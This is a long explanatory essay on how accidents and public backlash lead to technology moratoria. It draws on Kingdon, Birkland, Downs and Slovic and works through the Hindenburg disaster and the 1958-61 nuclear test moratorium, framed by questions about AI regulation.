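# How public backlash against a technology leads to moratoria: the Hindenburg and other cases, and what they suggest about AI

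## How an accident can become a moratorium

A moratorium on a technology is a halt that a legislature, a regulator or the people doing the work declare to be temporary. Several well-known halts came after an accident or some other visible harm, and after a backlash: a broad and organised turn of the public against the technology, visible in polls, protests, votes or a refusal to buy. Passenger airships, for instance, went out of use after the German airship Hindenburg burned in front of cameras in 1937. Many other accidents, some of them far deadlier, led only to a repair, after which the technology went back into service. Political scientists and psychologists have worked on parts of the difference since the 1970s. More recently AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, went through some of the same history for lessons about AI, in *What stops valuable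 technologies from being pursued?*

### Four kinds of halt

People use the word "moratorium" loosely, for at least four different things. In a moratorium proper, those who declare the halt say it is temporary. For example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from late 1958 until 1961 while they negotiated over a treaty. A ban is a legal prohibition with no end date, and AI Impacts gives Italy's ban on nuclear power as an example. In a de facto moratorium, authorities halt a technology by withholding approvals rather than by passing a law. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that campaigners have used against various technologies, uses this term for the European Union's halt on genetically modified crops. Abandonment is when builders, funders or customers give up a technology without being ordered to, as they did with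 the passenger airship.

The differences matter mostly for how a halt ends. A moratorium can expire on its own. Ending a ban requires enough votes to repeal it, and ending a de facto moratorium requires an official to sign an approval that colleagues have been refusing to sign. An abandoned technology remains legal, but it returns only if an investor thinks it can make money.

### The steps, and where they fail

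An accident can lead to a moratorium in seven steps. First, an event does visible harm. Second, images and reports of it spread. Third, opinion changes. Fourth, organised groups take up the event. Fifth, a body with the power to stop the activity does so. Sixth, the halt takes some legal or commercial form. Seventh, the halt either has an exit condition, meaning a stated test for ending it, or has none. This order is a simplification, since groups often exist long before the accident they make use of, but it helps show where a given reaction stalled.

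Only some events can start the process. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that brings a neglected problem to officials' attention. Disaster researchers mostly use a tighter definition that Thomas Birkland published in 1997, and which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues quote in *During Disaster* (2021). A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm falls on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so no company or ministry can settle on an account before the news gets out. Birkland included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which disasters will have this effect.

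Slow harms tend to fail at this first step. Officials see them as statistics that worsen over months or years, and there is no single day when everyone hears the news. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19, which dominated the agendas of Congress and the press, was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because experts had expected a pandemic and it did not happen in one particular place. They admit the distinction is not sharp. When cases pile up within a few months, as with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, the effect is much like that of a sudden accident.

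Most people learn of an accident from others rather than experiencing it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) borrows from communications theory to describe information about a risk as a signal that passes through relays, each of which strengthens or weakens it. These relays, which the paper calls "stations", include the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, the news media, activist groups and circles of friends. The signal can be strengthened by the volume of information, open disagreement among experts, dramatisation, and symbols, such as the mushroom cloud that comes to mind when people hear about nuclear energy. The effects then spread to parties unconnected to the event. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption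 of the cheese from all producers then fell by over 25 per cent.

The same relays can weaken a signal. Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious, well-documented hazards that drew relatively little public interest. So a technology can do a lot of harm without provoking a public reaction that campaigners could use.

Whether attention then turns into opposition depends a good deal on the type of hazard. Risk analysts multiply the probability of an event by the damage it would do, but lay people take more into account. The psychologist Paul Slovic studied what else matters to them by asking them to characterise and rate hazardous activities and technologies. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews research of this kind, in which two groups of qualities stand out. One is dread, which goes with hazards that seem uncontrollable and could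 kill many people at once. The other is unfamiliarity, which goes with hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects.

This is one reason the number of deaths is such a poor guide to the size of a backlash. Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, call what an event seems to foretell its "signal value". A train wreck can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because trains are familiar and people know roughly why they crash. A small accident in a reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory may alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that the operators do not understand the technology and that worse accidents will follow. They add that the wider damage often depends less on the injuries than on whether the responsible institutions look adequate and whether there is somebody to blame. An industry with a familiar product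 and a credible investigator has a decent chance of stopping the backlash at this stage.

Organised groups then get involved. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy field. They can also mobilise interest groups, some of which try to expand the issue while others try to contain it. A group can try to contain it by insisting that nobody could have foreseen the event, which, as DeLeo and colleagues note, shifts the blame from human failing to chance. Where a conflict is already bitter, more attention may produce no policy at all. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings in the United States, after which each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem and its own remedy.

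A group that wins the argument still needs a body that can act on it. Kingdon's theory explains this step through three separate streams: problems that compete for attention, policies that specialists have worked out in advance, and politics, which covers the party in power, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window opens when the three come together. Attention is the most volatile element, but Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress in *Multiple streams analysis* that even a dramatic shift of attention may change nothing unless policymakers are both willing and able to solve the problem. Unlike most other remedies, a halt needs little design, so a legislature that does not know how to make a technology safe can still vote to stop it.

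A halt is also easier to get when a project needs permission, because one body can stop the project by refusing. Political scientists call this a veto point. Passing a law takes the agreement of many people, whereas a single agency may be able to withhold a permit. According to AI Impacts, regulators have an incentive to refuse, because the public blames them when something they approved goes wrong, gives them little credit when it goes well, and does not hold them to account for good things they failed to approve. If that is right, a technology that needs a new permit for every project is much easier to stop than one that anyone may use until a new law forbids it.

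Public anger, organised groups and legislative action don't always lead to a halt. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The spill broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. According to AI Impacts, the act phased in double hulls and kept some tankers out of Prince William Sound, where the spill had happened. Oil shipping continued. Tankers had no ready substitute that offered most of the same benefits, and double hulls were a known fix. Both facts probably mattered more than the strength of public feeling.

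The condition for ending a halt comes last, and advocates have little reason to dwell on it while they are winning. Without a clear test, the industry doesn't know what it has to achieve, and some tests are close to impossible to pass. AI Impacts describes such a case in geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by, for example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Opponents object to experiments partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe, but the evidence on safety is missing because they have stopped even small experiments.

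### How long a reaction lasts

The theories disagree most about duration, though part of the disagreement goes away once one asks what exactly is supposed to last.

In a book on Kingdon's framework, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his window as an often fleeting opportunity. DeLeo and colleagues say it lasts roughly as long as the public and the media are occupied with the disaster and the recovery. They also cite research in which single events tended not to open a window, and experience had to accumulate over several. A law passed while the window is open can remain in force after it closes.

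The American economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how public interest fades. His *Up and down with ecology* (1972) argues that public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem is important and unsolved. He describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, only experts and a few interest groups are worried. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are very confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that millions of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as some people feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue is usually starting to attract attention. In the fifth, the problem remains unsolved and gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals of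 interest.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle, and that they generally have three traits: a minority suffers from the problem much more than the majority does, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting to watch. Many technological harms fit this description well. He also acknowledged that the agencies and programmes governments create at the peak of concern almost always persist after the public has moved on. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a later study of his scheme, found that organisational activity peaks during or immediately after the height of public concern, as one would expect if officials set up agencies and programmes while they have the chance.

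The third stage of Downs's cycle, when people realise what they would have to give up to solve a problem, seems the most important for halts. Downs wrote about social problems such as poverty and smog, so applying his cycle to halts is an inference. If stopping a technology means that millions of people give up something they use, they will notice, and support for the halt should weaken. If a good substitute is available, people never reach that stage, and the halt can outlast any interest in the accident.

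Birkland is more optimistic than Downs about lasting effects. In DeLeo and colleagues' reading, both think that concern rises suddenly and then falls, but Birkland thinks an event can change institutions and attitudes for the long term. Downs had already accepted that institutional changes could last, so the two disagree mainly about attitudes. Some polling evidence favours Birkland. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed about a decade of American surveys and found that support for environmental protection held up even though pollution had largely dropped off the list of problems people named as the biggest.

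Slovic's approach does not predict a specific duration for the public's reaction. If dread and unfamiliarity drive the reaction, it should last as long as the hazard keeps those qualities, and fade as people get used to the technology. A halt may interfere with that, because people cannot get used to something nobody is allowed to run. Kasperson and colleagues list enduring attitudes among the effects of an amplified risk, along with stigma, the bad image that makes people avoid a place or a product. They left how long stigma lasts as a question for research. Their framework is useful for explaining why a reaction is large but of little help in predicting when it will end.

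### Two ways to misread the cases

Studying backlash only through famous bans creates a selection problem. Suppose that a hundred accidents are captured on dramatic film and five of them lead to bans. Someone who studies only those five will find film in every case and may conclude that film causes bans, although the other ninety-five filmed accidents led to none. Existing collections also lean toward cases that led to change. Of the twelve entries in AI Impacts' list of warning signs, ten led to a policy change. The exceptions are extreme weather, whose effect on climate policy is unclear, and the hypothesis that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, which led to some efforts to ban risky virus research but no significant change. The list was meant as a set of examples rather than a sample, so it can't be used to estimate how often warning signs lead to policy changes.

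The other mistake is to credit an accident with ending something that was already ending. A spectacular failure makes a better story than a lack of orders, and opponents go on citing it for decades. AI Impacts suggests that they may cite such an event because it changed the technology's course, or only because it is a memorable example for people who would have objected anyway. The group could not say how much each explanation contributes, and its own list of events shows why this is hard to determine. The group names the rise of European opposition to genetically modified crops as the result of each of two events, mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and rates both as having low relevance to those crops. The opposition may have been due mostly to one of them, to both together, or to neither.

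The best available way to address the second problem is to ask what would have happened without the accident. Nobody can observe this, but some evidence helps. Orders, funding and traffic in the years before the accident show whether the technology was growing or already declining. Comparing countries that saw the same pictures but reacted differently shows how much of the reaction was due to local politics. Nuclear power, for example, remained far more acceptable in France than in Italy.

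The remedy for the selection problem is to compare halts that lasted with halts that ended, and with accidents that led to a repair instead. With so few cases, this comparison can support a judgement about plausible causes but can't measure an effect. It can still rule out some popular explanations, and an obvious candidate is the claim that the Hindenburg fire alone ended airship travel.

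## The Hindenburg and the end of passenger airships

In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a professor of artificial intelligence at Oxford, told the Guardian that the Hindenburg disaster "destroyed global interest in airships" and left them "a dead technology from that point on". He said AI runs a similar risk. He made the remark in the same week that he gave the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026). It also appears in The News International's *Could global AI race end in ‘Hindenburg-style disaster’?*.

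No large rigid airship returned to passenger service after the Hindenburg fire in 1937. But most of the countries that had built such ships had already given them up, and Germany, which had not, spent the following year trying to put a new one on the Atlantic route.

### The fire at Lakehurst

A rigid airship, or zeppelin, is a fabric-covered metal frame lifted by cells of light gas inside it. Hydrogen is cheap and lifts best, but it burns. Helium does not burn, and Time's *Transport Helium to Germany* (1938) put its lifting power at 92 per cent of hydrogen's. In the 1930s practically all of the world's helium came from the United States, and the Hindenburg used hydrogen for lift.

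The ship had made ten trips to the United States in 1936 without incident. On the evening of 3 May 1937 it left Frankfurt for the first North American crossing of the new season, with 36 passengers and 61 crew. *The Loss of the “Hindenburg”* (1937), the American accident report, records that it was due at the naval air station at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on the morning of 6 May, and that bad winds delayed the landing until the evening. Thunderstorms then delayed it further. The crew dropped the landing ropes from about 200 feet, and about four minutes later, at 7:25 p.m. local time, fire broke out near the stern. The burning ship reached the ground in little more than half a minute. In his first message, included in the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937), the station's commander reported "a total loss from a hydrogen fire" during an otherwise normal landing. Thirteen passengers,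 22 crew members and one man on the ground died. Sixty-two of the people on board survived.

Investigators never determined what ignited the hydrogen. Hugo Eckener, the head of airship development at the Zeppelin company, first mentioned sabotage but later believed that a static spark had ignited leaking gas. Neither the German nor the American inquiry endorsed sabotage. The remedy, however, was immediately obvious. Eckener said "We must have helium" when he heard the news, according to Time.

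The Hindenburg disaster was a focusing event, and few earlier accidents had such a large audience. The season's first transatlantic arrival had drawn many journalists, including four newsreel teams, who missed the moment of ignition but filmed nearly everything after it. Press photographers and spectators took still pictures. Herbert Morrison, a reporter for the Chicago radio station WLS, was trying out a recording machine for a delayed broadcast, and listeners heard his horrified commentary the next day. Editors later laid parts of it over the newsreel footage, so modern viewers see and hear the two together.

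### Most countries had already stopped

Britain had given up airships after a crash seven years earlier. In October 1930 the government's new airship, R101, crashed in northern France at night on its way to India, and its hydrogen caught fire. Forty-eight of the 54 people on board died, including the air minister. Britain then stopped building airships and scrapped R100, a second large ship that had flown to Canada and back that summer. The decision also saved money during the Depression, so the crash may not have been the only reason. Still, the government made it right after the crash, even though there was no film of the crash to stir up the public.

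The worst of these accidents was the loss of the USS Akron, an American naval scout airship, in a storm off the New Jersey coast on 4 April 1933. It killed 73 of the 76 men on board, about twice as many as died in the Hindenburg. The Akron carried helium, which prevented a fire but not the crash. The Spectator (1933), a British weekly, called the record of large airships "a black one" and expected the United States to follow Britain and stop building them. It acknowledged that aeroplanes were still a long way from a regular ocean service, but thought the future belonged to them. The Akron's sister ship, the Macon, was lost in February 1935, and a few months later The Spectator (1935) reported that this had slowed American airship policy considerably.

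How well people remember an accident is a poor guide to how much it changed. Few people now remember the Akron, which crashed at sea, where nobody could film it, and killed naval airmen rather than paying passengers. As with Kasperson and colleagues' train wrecks, a high death toll was not enough to make it memorable. Yet the Akron and the Macon probably did more than the Hindenburg to end the building of large airships in the United States. Time's *Transport*, written before the Hindenburg fire, reviewed the British and American losses and concluded that they had left the American public with "a profound apathy" towards further airship experiments.

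In Germany the business was growing. By Time's count, the Graf Zeppelin, in service since 1928, had carried some 13,000 passengers without harm, mostly on the South Atlantic route. The Spectator (1936) reported that Germany's civil airships together had carried over 50,000 passengers without a fatal accident. Eckener (1937) gave American engineers the Hindenburg's costs and revenues in *The Airship and Its Place in Modern Transportation* to show how cheaply it ran. The Hindenburg's American agents announced eighteen round trips for 1937, eight more than the year before. A sister ship, LZ 130, was already under construction.

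The commercial case was weaker than this suggests. The Hindenburg almost broke even in its first year, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Hindenburg Disaster*, but its owner received money from the German state. Its last crossing was half full. The return flight was sold out, though the *Hindenburg Disaster Passenger List* attributes that largely to people who wanted to arrive in style for the coronation of George VI. In May 1937, passenger airships were a promising, subsidised business in Germany, but the other countries that had tried them had given them up.

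### From the fire to the scrapyard

Within days Hitler ordered the transatlantic service to stop. The Spectator (1937) reported on 14 May that the order would last until the government had considered the situation more fully, and that the Graf Zeppelin would stay in Germany "for the moment". The airship never carried passengers again. Meanwhile Hermann Göring, the air minister, told the builders to hurry up with LZ 130, so the German halt began as a moratorium in the strict sense. Eckener soon set a condition for ending it when he vowed never again to use hydrogen in a passenger ship.

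That left the decision to the United States, and its government was at first willing to help. On 25 May 1937, less than three weeks after the fire, Roosevelt sent Congress the advice of five of his Cabinet secretaries (*Recommendation on a Policy for Helium Export*, 1937). They wanted the government to sell helium abroad for commercial airships, partly for "safeguarding the lives of passengers on airships". They thought the military risk was manageable because airships lose helium so quickly that the United States could ground a foreign fleet by cutting off the supply. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, was one of the five who signed.

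Eckener went to Washington and assured a Senate subcommittee that Germany would never again need zeppelins in war, because they were easy targets for fighter planes, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Not for Warfare* (1937). Congress passed a law that year allowing helium exports for non-military purposes, and in December the board in charge of munitions exports approved an allotment for the Zeppelin company, as the Otago Daily Times' *German Airship* (1937) reported.

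By January 1938, flights were planned to resume in June. Time gave Germany's helium quota for the year as 17.9 million cubic feet. LZ 130 needed about 7 million to fill it and would lose about 300,000 on each crossing, so filling it and flying eighteen round trips would take about 17.8 million, almost exactly the quota. A German freighter was about to dock at Houston with 486 empty steel cylinders, and Time's *The Cabinet* reported that an official had signed an export licence for the first 2 million cubic feet.

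Then, in March 1938, Germany annexed Austria. Ickes refused to release the helium because he was "not persuaded that it will not be used for military purposes", as quoted in The Spectator's *For Military Purposes* (1938). The magazine found his reasoning inconsistent, since America freely exported a dozen other goods with extensive military uses.

Ickes could block the helium sale alone because the law required all six members of a government board to agree, a clear example of a veto point. The other five disagreed with him, and according to Papers Past's *Helium Ban*, a New Zealand newspaper report of July 1938, the heads of the army and the navy also told Roosevelt that the gas would not give Germany a militarily important weapon. Roosevelt announced in May that he had no legal power to overrule Ickes. The White House said the refusal could be lifted only if every board member agreed that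 the sale had no military importance, which in practice meant that Ickes had to change his mind.

The same newspaper report cited unnamed observers in Washington who attributed the outcome to domestic politics and Ickes's ambitions. His stated worry had some basis, though, given what Germany later did with the ship. Either way, he was not acting out of fear of airships. He recommended selling the gas three weeks after the fire, when the film was still fresh in people's minds, and blocked the sale ten months later, after Germany had taken over Austria. Time noted that the United States also released 220,000 cubic feet of helium to Poland for a balloon ascent while it was refusing Germany.

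After the refusal, Eckener said he did not see how zeppelin traffic could continue, according to *Helium Gas*, a dispatch from Washington dated 11 May 1938 in Papers Past. He met Roosevelt ten days later and sailed home still hopeful, but the helium never arrived.

The company filled LZ 130 with hydrogen and flew it for the first time on 14 September 1938. The German air ministry let it fly for a year on condition that it carried no passengers. It made 30 flights, some for propaganda. On one, it dropped leaflets for Hitler over the Sudetenland. In the summer of 1939 it flew along the British coast with radio equipment to look for radar stations. In April 1940 the government had both remaining zeppelins broken up, and the metal went into military aircraft.

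No country seems to have passed a general law against airships in these three years. The legal measures were much narrower: Hitler's order to suspend one service, an American refusal to sell helium to one country, and a condition on the papers of one ship. The one new statute, the American helium law, was meant to make airships safer to fly. Smaller airships without a rigid frame, known as blimps, stayed in use. *Will she be queen of the sky?*, an American magazine article from the war years, describes them patrolling the American coasts at a time when many people thought airships had ended in 1937.

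### What the public thought

The usual explanation for the end of passenger airships is that the public lost confidence in them. Columbia Journalism Review, for instance, has written that the disaster "shattered public confidence in dirigibles" and ended the era of the airship. This may well be true, but there is little direct evidence for it. There seem to be no polls from 1937 or 1938 that asked people whether they would fly in an airship. The service also stopped within days of the fire, so bookings can't show whether customers would have stayed away.

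The remaining evidence comes mostly from the press, and the surviving examples here are largely from Britain and New Zealand. Few of these writers wanted airships to stop. Two days after the fire, the New Zealand Herald's editorial *The Airship Disaster* (1937) argued that no airship should carry paying passengers unless it used helium. The Spectator thought Hitler had been wise to suspend the Atlantic service, but hoped that Germany would overcome its difficulties and go on developing it. *Future of Airships* (Papers Past) reports that in July Hans Luther, until recently the German ambassador in Washington, told reporters in Auckland that Germany firmly intended to continue, and that airships should become popular once the danger of fire was gone. Luther had an obvious interest in sounding confident, and newspaper editors' views may differ from those of the travelling public. Even so, a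 broad turn against airships would probably have produced more opposition in the papers.

Some writers were more doubtful, but largely about the economics. An article from the same month in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past accepted that Germany had shown it could run a regular service across both the North and South Atlantic. It said the disaster must temper any optimism, and asked whether a helium service could pay for itself and whether an airship could compete with an aeroplane.

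German opinion is even harder to judge. The government kept the newsreel out of cinemas for as long as it was in power and honoured the German dead much like fallen soldiers. It also forbade people to collect money for a new airship, so it presumably expected that some people would give.

It had good reason to expect that. In August 1908 an earlier zeppelin, LZ 4, came down near Stuttgart with engine trouble during a long-distance trial. A storm tore it from its moorings, and it caught fire and was destroyed in front of a large crowd. Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin had staked his company on the trial and seemed finished, but Germans sent him more than six million marks, which he used to found the firm that later built the Hindenburg.

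Both accidents were hydrogen fires that destroyed a famous airship in public during a landing stop, but people reacted very differently, for several reasons. Nobody died in the LZ 4 fire. The count was a national hero, and his admirers saw the loss as a setback to a German achievement. No aeroplane of 1908 could carry passengers on a useful journey, so airships were the only hope for people who wanted to travel by air. The comparison shows that pictures of a burning airship are not enough on their own to turn people against airships, though it doesn't show that the public would have rallied again in 1937.

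### Aeroplanes, cost and the war

If Ickes had agreed to the sale, LZ 130 would have started flying the Atlantic in June 1938, but it would almost certainly have needed a larger subsidy than the Hindenburg, which had not quite made a profit. Helium lifts less than hydrogen, so the company had redesigned the passenger decks for 40 people, against 72 on the Hindenburg. The Spectator put the cost of helium at about 30 times that of hydrogen, and by Time's figures the gas lost on each round trip would have cost at least $6,000, or $75 per berth each way on a full ship. Germany would also have had to find dollars to pay for the gas.

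Even with American helium, LZ 130 could have run for only about fifteen months before the war stopped it in September 1939. By then it would also have had competition from aeroplanes. The airline Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat that summer, and its aircraft were much faster than the Hindenburg, which had cruised at about 80 miles per hour. Airships were quieter and roomier, and some travellers would have paid for that, as they did on ocean liners. But the airship's main advantage over the liner was speed, and the aeroplane was faster than both.

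If the Hindenburg had landed safely, it would probably have flown its eighteen round trips in 1937 and continued through 1938 and the summer of 1939, alongside LZ 130. The war would still have ended the service, and the government would still have wanted the aluminium in the airships' frames for aircraft. By 1945 airlines had long-range aeroplanes and crews with years of wartime experience flying over oceans. Someone might still have built a new airship, since American companies had hoped that LZ 130 would revive their own industry, but they would have had to ask investors to back something slower than an aeroplane.

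### How much the backlash explains

The fire stopped the German service in May 1937 and ended the use of hydrogen for paying passengers on large airships. Without the fire, the service would probably have lasted about two more years. Public fear may have contributed to these outcomes, but Hitler, Eckener and the air ministry made the decisions, and they could see that hydrogen was dangerous without any public pressure. There is little sign of an organised backlash in 1937 or 1938. There were no known campaigns to ban airships, and the American government first responded by trying to make them safer.

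Two other things kept passenger airships from returning. The United States, out of hostility to Germany, refused to supply the helium needed to replace hydrogen, and by the end of the war aeroplanes had taken the airships' place. Aeroplanes probably mattered more in the long run, because even with a new helium agreement, they would still have been faster and cheaper to run.

The film may have had its largest effect after 1945, when anyone proposing a passenger airship had to deal with an image that nearly everybody knew. This could have put off investors, but nobody seems to have measured the effect, and the poor commercial case gave them reason to stay away regardless. Wooldridge's description fits the hydrogen passenger ship fairly well, on the available evidence, but it overstates the fire's effect on airships in general. Their decline had started in Britain and America years before, and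 aeroplanes would very likely have completed it without the fire.

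## Fallout and the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test provoked a great deal of opposition to nuclear testing in Asia, Europe and the United States, whereas the Hindenburg fire had led to little organised opposition to airships. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a testing moratorium in late 1958. It lasted almost three years, although powerful people in each country believed their country needed the tests to keep up in the arms race.

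### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed on behalf of the United Nations. They expected the test, called Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, the force of six million tons of TNT, but it yielded 15. According to *66 years ago*, an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, the bomb used a new kind of fuel, the laboratory's scientists miscalculated the yield, and fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. Fallout is radioactive debris that falls back to the ground after an explosion, and in this case it was mixed with pulverised coral.

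*The Bravo Accident* lists 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen among those who received significant exposure, and attributes the exposure to an unexpected shift in the wind, as the American government did at the time. However, the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, cites a 2013 government study that found the explosion dumped fallout nearby because it was so violent and so close to the ground. The people of Rongelap, 110 miles away, waited two days for evacuation.

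The fishermen were the crew of the Lucky Dragon, a tuna boat working 14 miles outside the official danger area. The US Navy had drawn that area to keep spies away rather than to protect health. Later research estimated the crew's dose at 290 roentgens, when the limit for the American atomic agency's staff was 3.9. One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

Bravo almost fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, except that the American government knew about the accident two weeks before the public did and had planned to say very little. That became impossible after the boat reached port on 14 March with a sick crew and Japanese newspapers took up the story. Fish was a staple food in Japan, so people who had never been near Bikini wondered whether the fish they ate was safe. Women in the Suginami district of Tokyo started a petition against hydrogen bombs, and by August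 1955 the national campaign that grew out of it had more than 30 million signatures, about a third of the population.

On 2 April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests. Later that month representatives of the Marshall Islanders asked the United Nations to end testing in their islands, or at least to make the United States take precautions and pay compensation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, advised against any moratorium. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, they thought that the United States was ahead in weapons technology and that the Soviet Union could use a halt to catch up and then break the agreement. Eisenhower's government reviewed the question and decided in June to continue testing.

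### Making an invisible harm visible

People's main worry about fallout was strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body handles much like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, children drink the milk, and some of the strontium ends up in their bones and teeth. Most people would never see fallout, and nobody could taste the strontium or identify a particular child it had made ill, so opponents needed scientists to measure it. As Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* recounts, traces of the tests began to turn up in mothers' milk and in children's teeth and bones.

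The best-known measurements came from St. Louis. In December 1958, a committee of scientists and local residents, including the biologist Barry Commoner, began asking families to send in their children's baby teeth. It collected about 300,000 over the following decade. The first results, published in Science in November 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in the teeth of children born as testing increased. The survey was clever campaigning as well as useful science, because every family that sent a tooth had a reason to follow the results. But it began after the moratorium had started, so it cannot have helped cause the moratorium, and any influence it had was on the 1963 treaty.

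In 1957 Linus Pauling, an American chemist and Nobel laureate, collected signatures from about 2,000 American scientists against nuclear testing. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists from many countries. By then Albert Schweitzer and the Pope had also spoken out, and Congress had held hearings on what radiation does to health. Government scientists answered that the doses were small, and the open disagreement among experts probably added to the alarm.

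The share of Americans who could explain fallout correctly rose from 17 per cent in March 1955 to 56 per cent in November 1961. In *The Politics of Failure*, a study of American opinion on arms control, Graham (1989) calls this the largest gain in public knowledge on any nuclear issue.

### What the polls found

People who feared fallout may not have wanted the tests to stop. Graham checked this against 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of elites. In July 1963, a week before the final negotiations in Moscow, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported another national survey.

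| Date and place | Question, in short | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 1954, US | Call off the remaining hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead | Graham |
| March 1955, US | Should the US continue its hydrogen bomb tests or stop them now? | 80% continue, 15% stop | Graham |
| May 1958, Minnesota | Should the government make its planned Pacific tests or cancel them? | 62% make them, 24% cancel | Graham |
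| March 1960, Minnesota | Is it a good or poor idea to start testing again this year? | 28% good, 51% poor | Graham |
| September 1961, Minnesota | Approve of the US testing again after Russia did? | 89% approve | Graham |
| July 1963, US | Favour or oppose a test-ban agreement with the Russians? | 73% favour, 17% oppose | Harris |

These answers are consistent because most Americans did not want their country to stop testing alone but were happy for both sides to stop. In the March 1955 poll, interviewers asked the 80 per cent who wanted to continue testing whether an agreement by all countries to stop would be a good idea, and 62 per cent of them said yes. Together with the people who wanted to stop anyway, about 65 per cent of the public would have accepted a joint halt, a year before testing became an election issue.

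Distrust of the Soviet Union explains most of the gap. In April 1957, 87 per cent of Minnesotans thought they could not count on Russia to stop testing if America did. Fear of fallout was real but limited. In the same month, 52 per cent of Americans thought fallout was a danger, but 61 per cent said in November 1961 that there was not enough in the air to endanger people at that point. Across several polls, only about 10 to 20 per cent gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or wanting a treaty.

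The March 1960 result is the only one in Graham's collection in which a majority opposed American tests in the atmosphere, and neither superpower was testing at the time. That majority had disappeared by early 1961, months before the Soviet Union resumed testing. Many people seem to have based their views on what the government was doing.

The British were somewhat more critical of the United States than Americans were. When Gallup asked in September 1961 whether recent American actions were to blame for the Soviet resumption of testing, 16 per cent in Britain said "considerably", against 5 per cent in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles and 26 per cent in New Delhi. Britain also had a larger protest movement for its size, and more than a hundred Labour members of parliament had petitioned for a test ban after Bravo. Japan had a full public backlash. In the United States the opposition was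 well organised, but most people did not share its demand that America stop testing first.

### Three years without tests

The Soviet Union had been proposing a joint halt to nuclear testing since 1955. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, it announced that it would stop on its own and invited the other nuclear powers to follow. Eisenhower was by then more interested in a halt than he had been in 1954. His science advisers, among them the physicist Hans Bethe, told him that seismographs could detect underground tests, and he proposed technical talks to the Soviet government without first consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and agreed that about 180 monitoring posts would be enough to police a ban.

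In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year at a time while diplomats worked on a treaty. The Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the British government all opposed this. The talks opened on 31 October, and the United States and Britain stopped testing. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in the autumn, exploded two more bombs in early November and then stopped as well. Each government had said only that it would not test for now, and there was no treaty.

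The three governments expected different things from the moratorium. Eisenhower hoped for a treaty with inspections, and he gave up little at first by halting tests, since the United States had carried out 77 in 1958 alone, according to Arms Control Wonk. The British had needed more tests to perfect their own hydrogen bomb, but that summer the Americans agreed to share weapon designs with them. Soviet aims are harder to establish. Calling for a halt had won the Soviet government goodwill abroad, and it probably hoped to get a halt without letting many foreigners into the country.

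The talks stalled over verification, or how each side could check that the other was keeping its word. Tests in the open air were easy to detect because their debris drifts across borders and aircraft can collect it. A test deep underground sends out only a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake. In September 1957, the United States had shown with a test called Rainier that it could explode a bomb entirely underground. This method made it possible to test without fallout, but it could also be used to cheat on a test ban.

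Bethe's reassuring estimate had relied on a single test series. New analysis by the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, and by the Livermore weapons laboratory suggested that underground tests would be much harder to identify. RAND also argued that a country could hide a test by setting off the explosion in a large cavity, which would muffle it. The technical objection was serious, although Livermore designed bombs and had an obvious interest in testing them. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, which the Soviet government regarded as espionage. The moratorium was supposed to end with a treaty, but the two sides could not agree on inspections, the treaty's most important clause.

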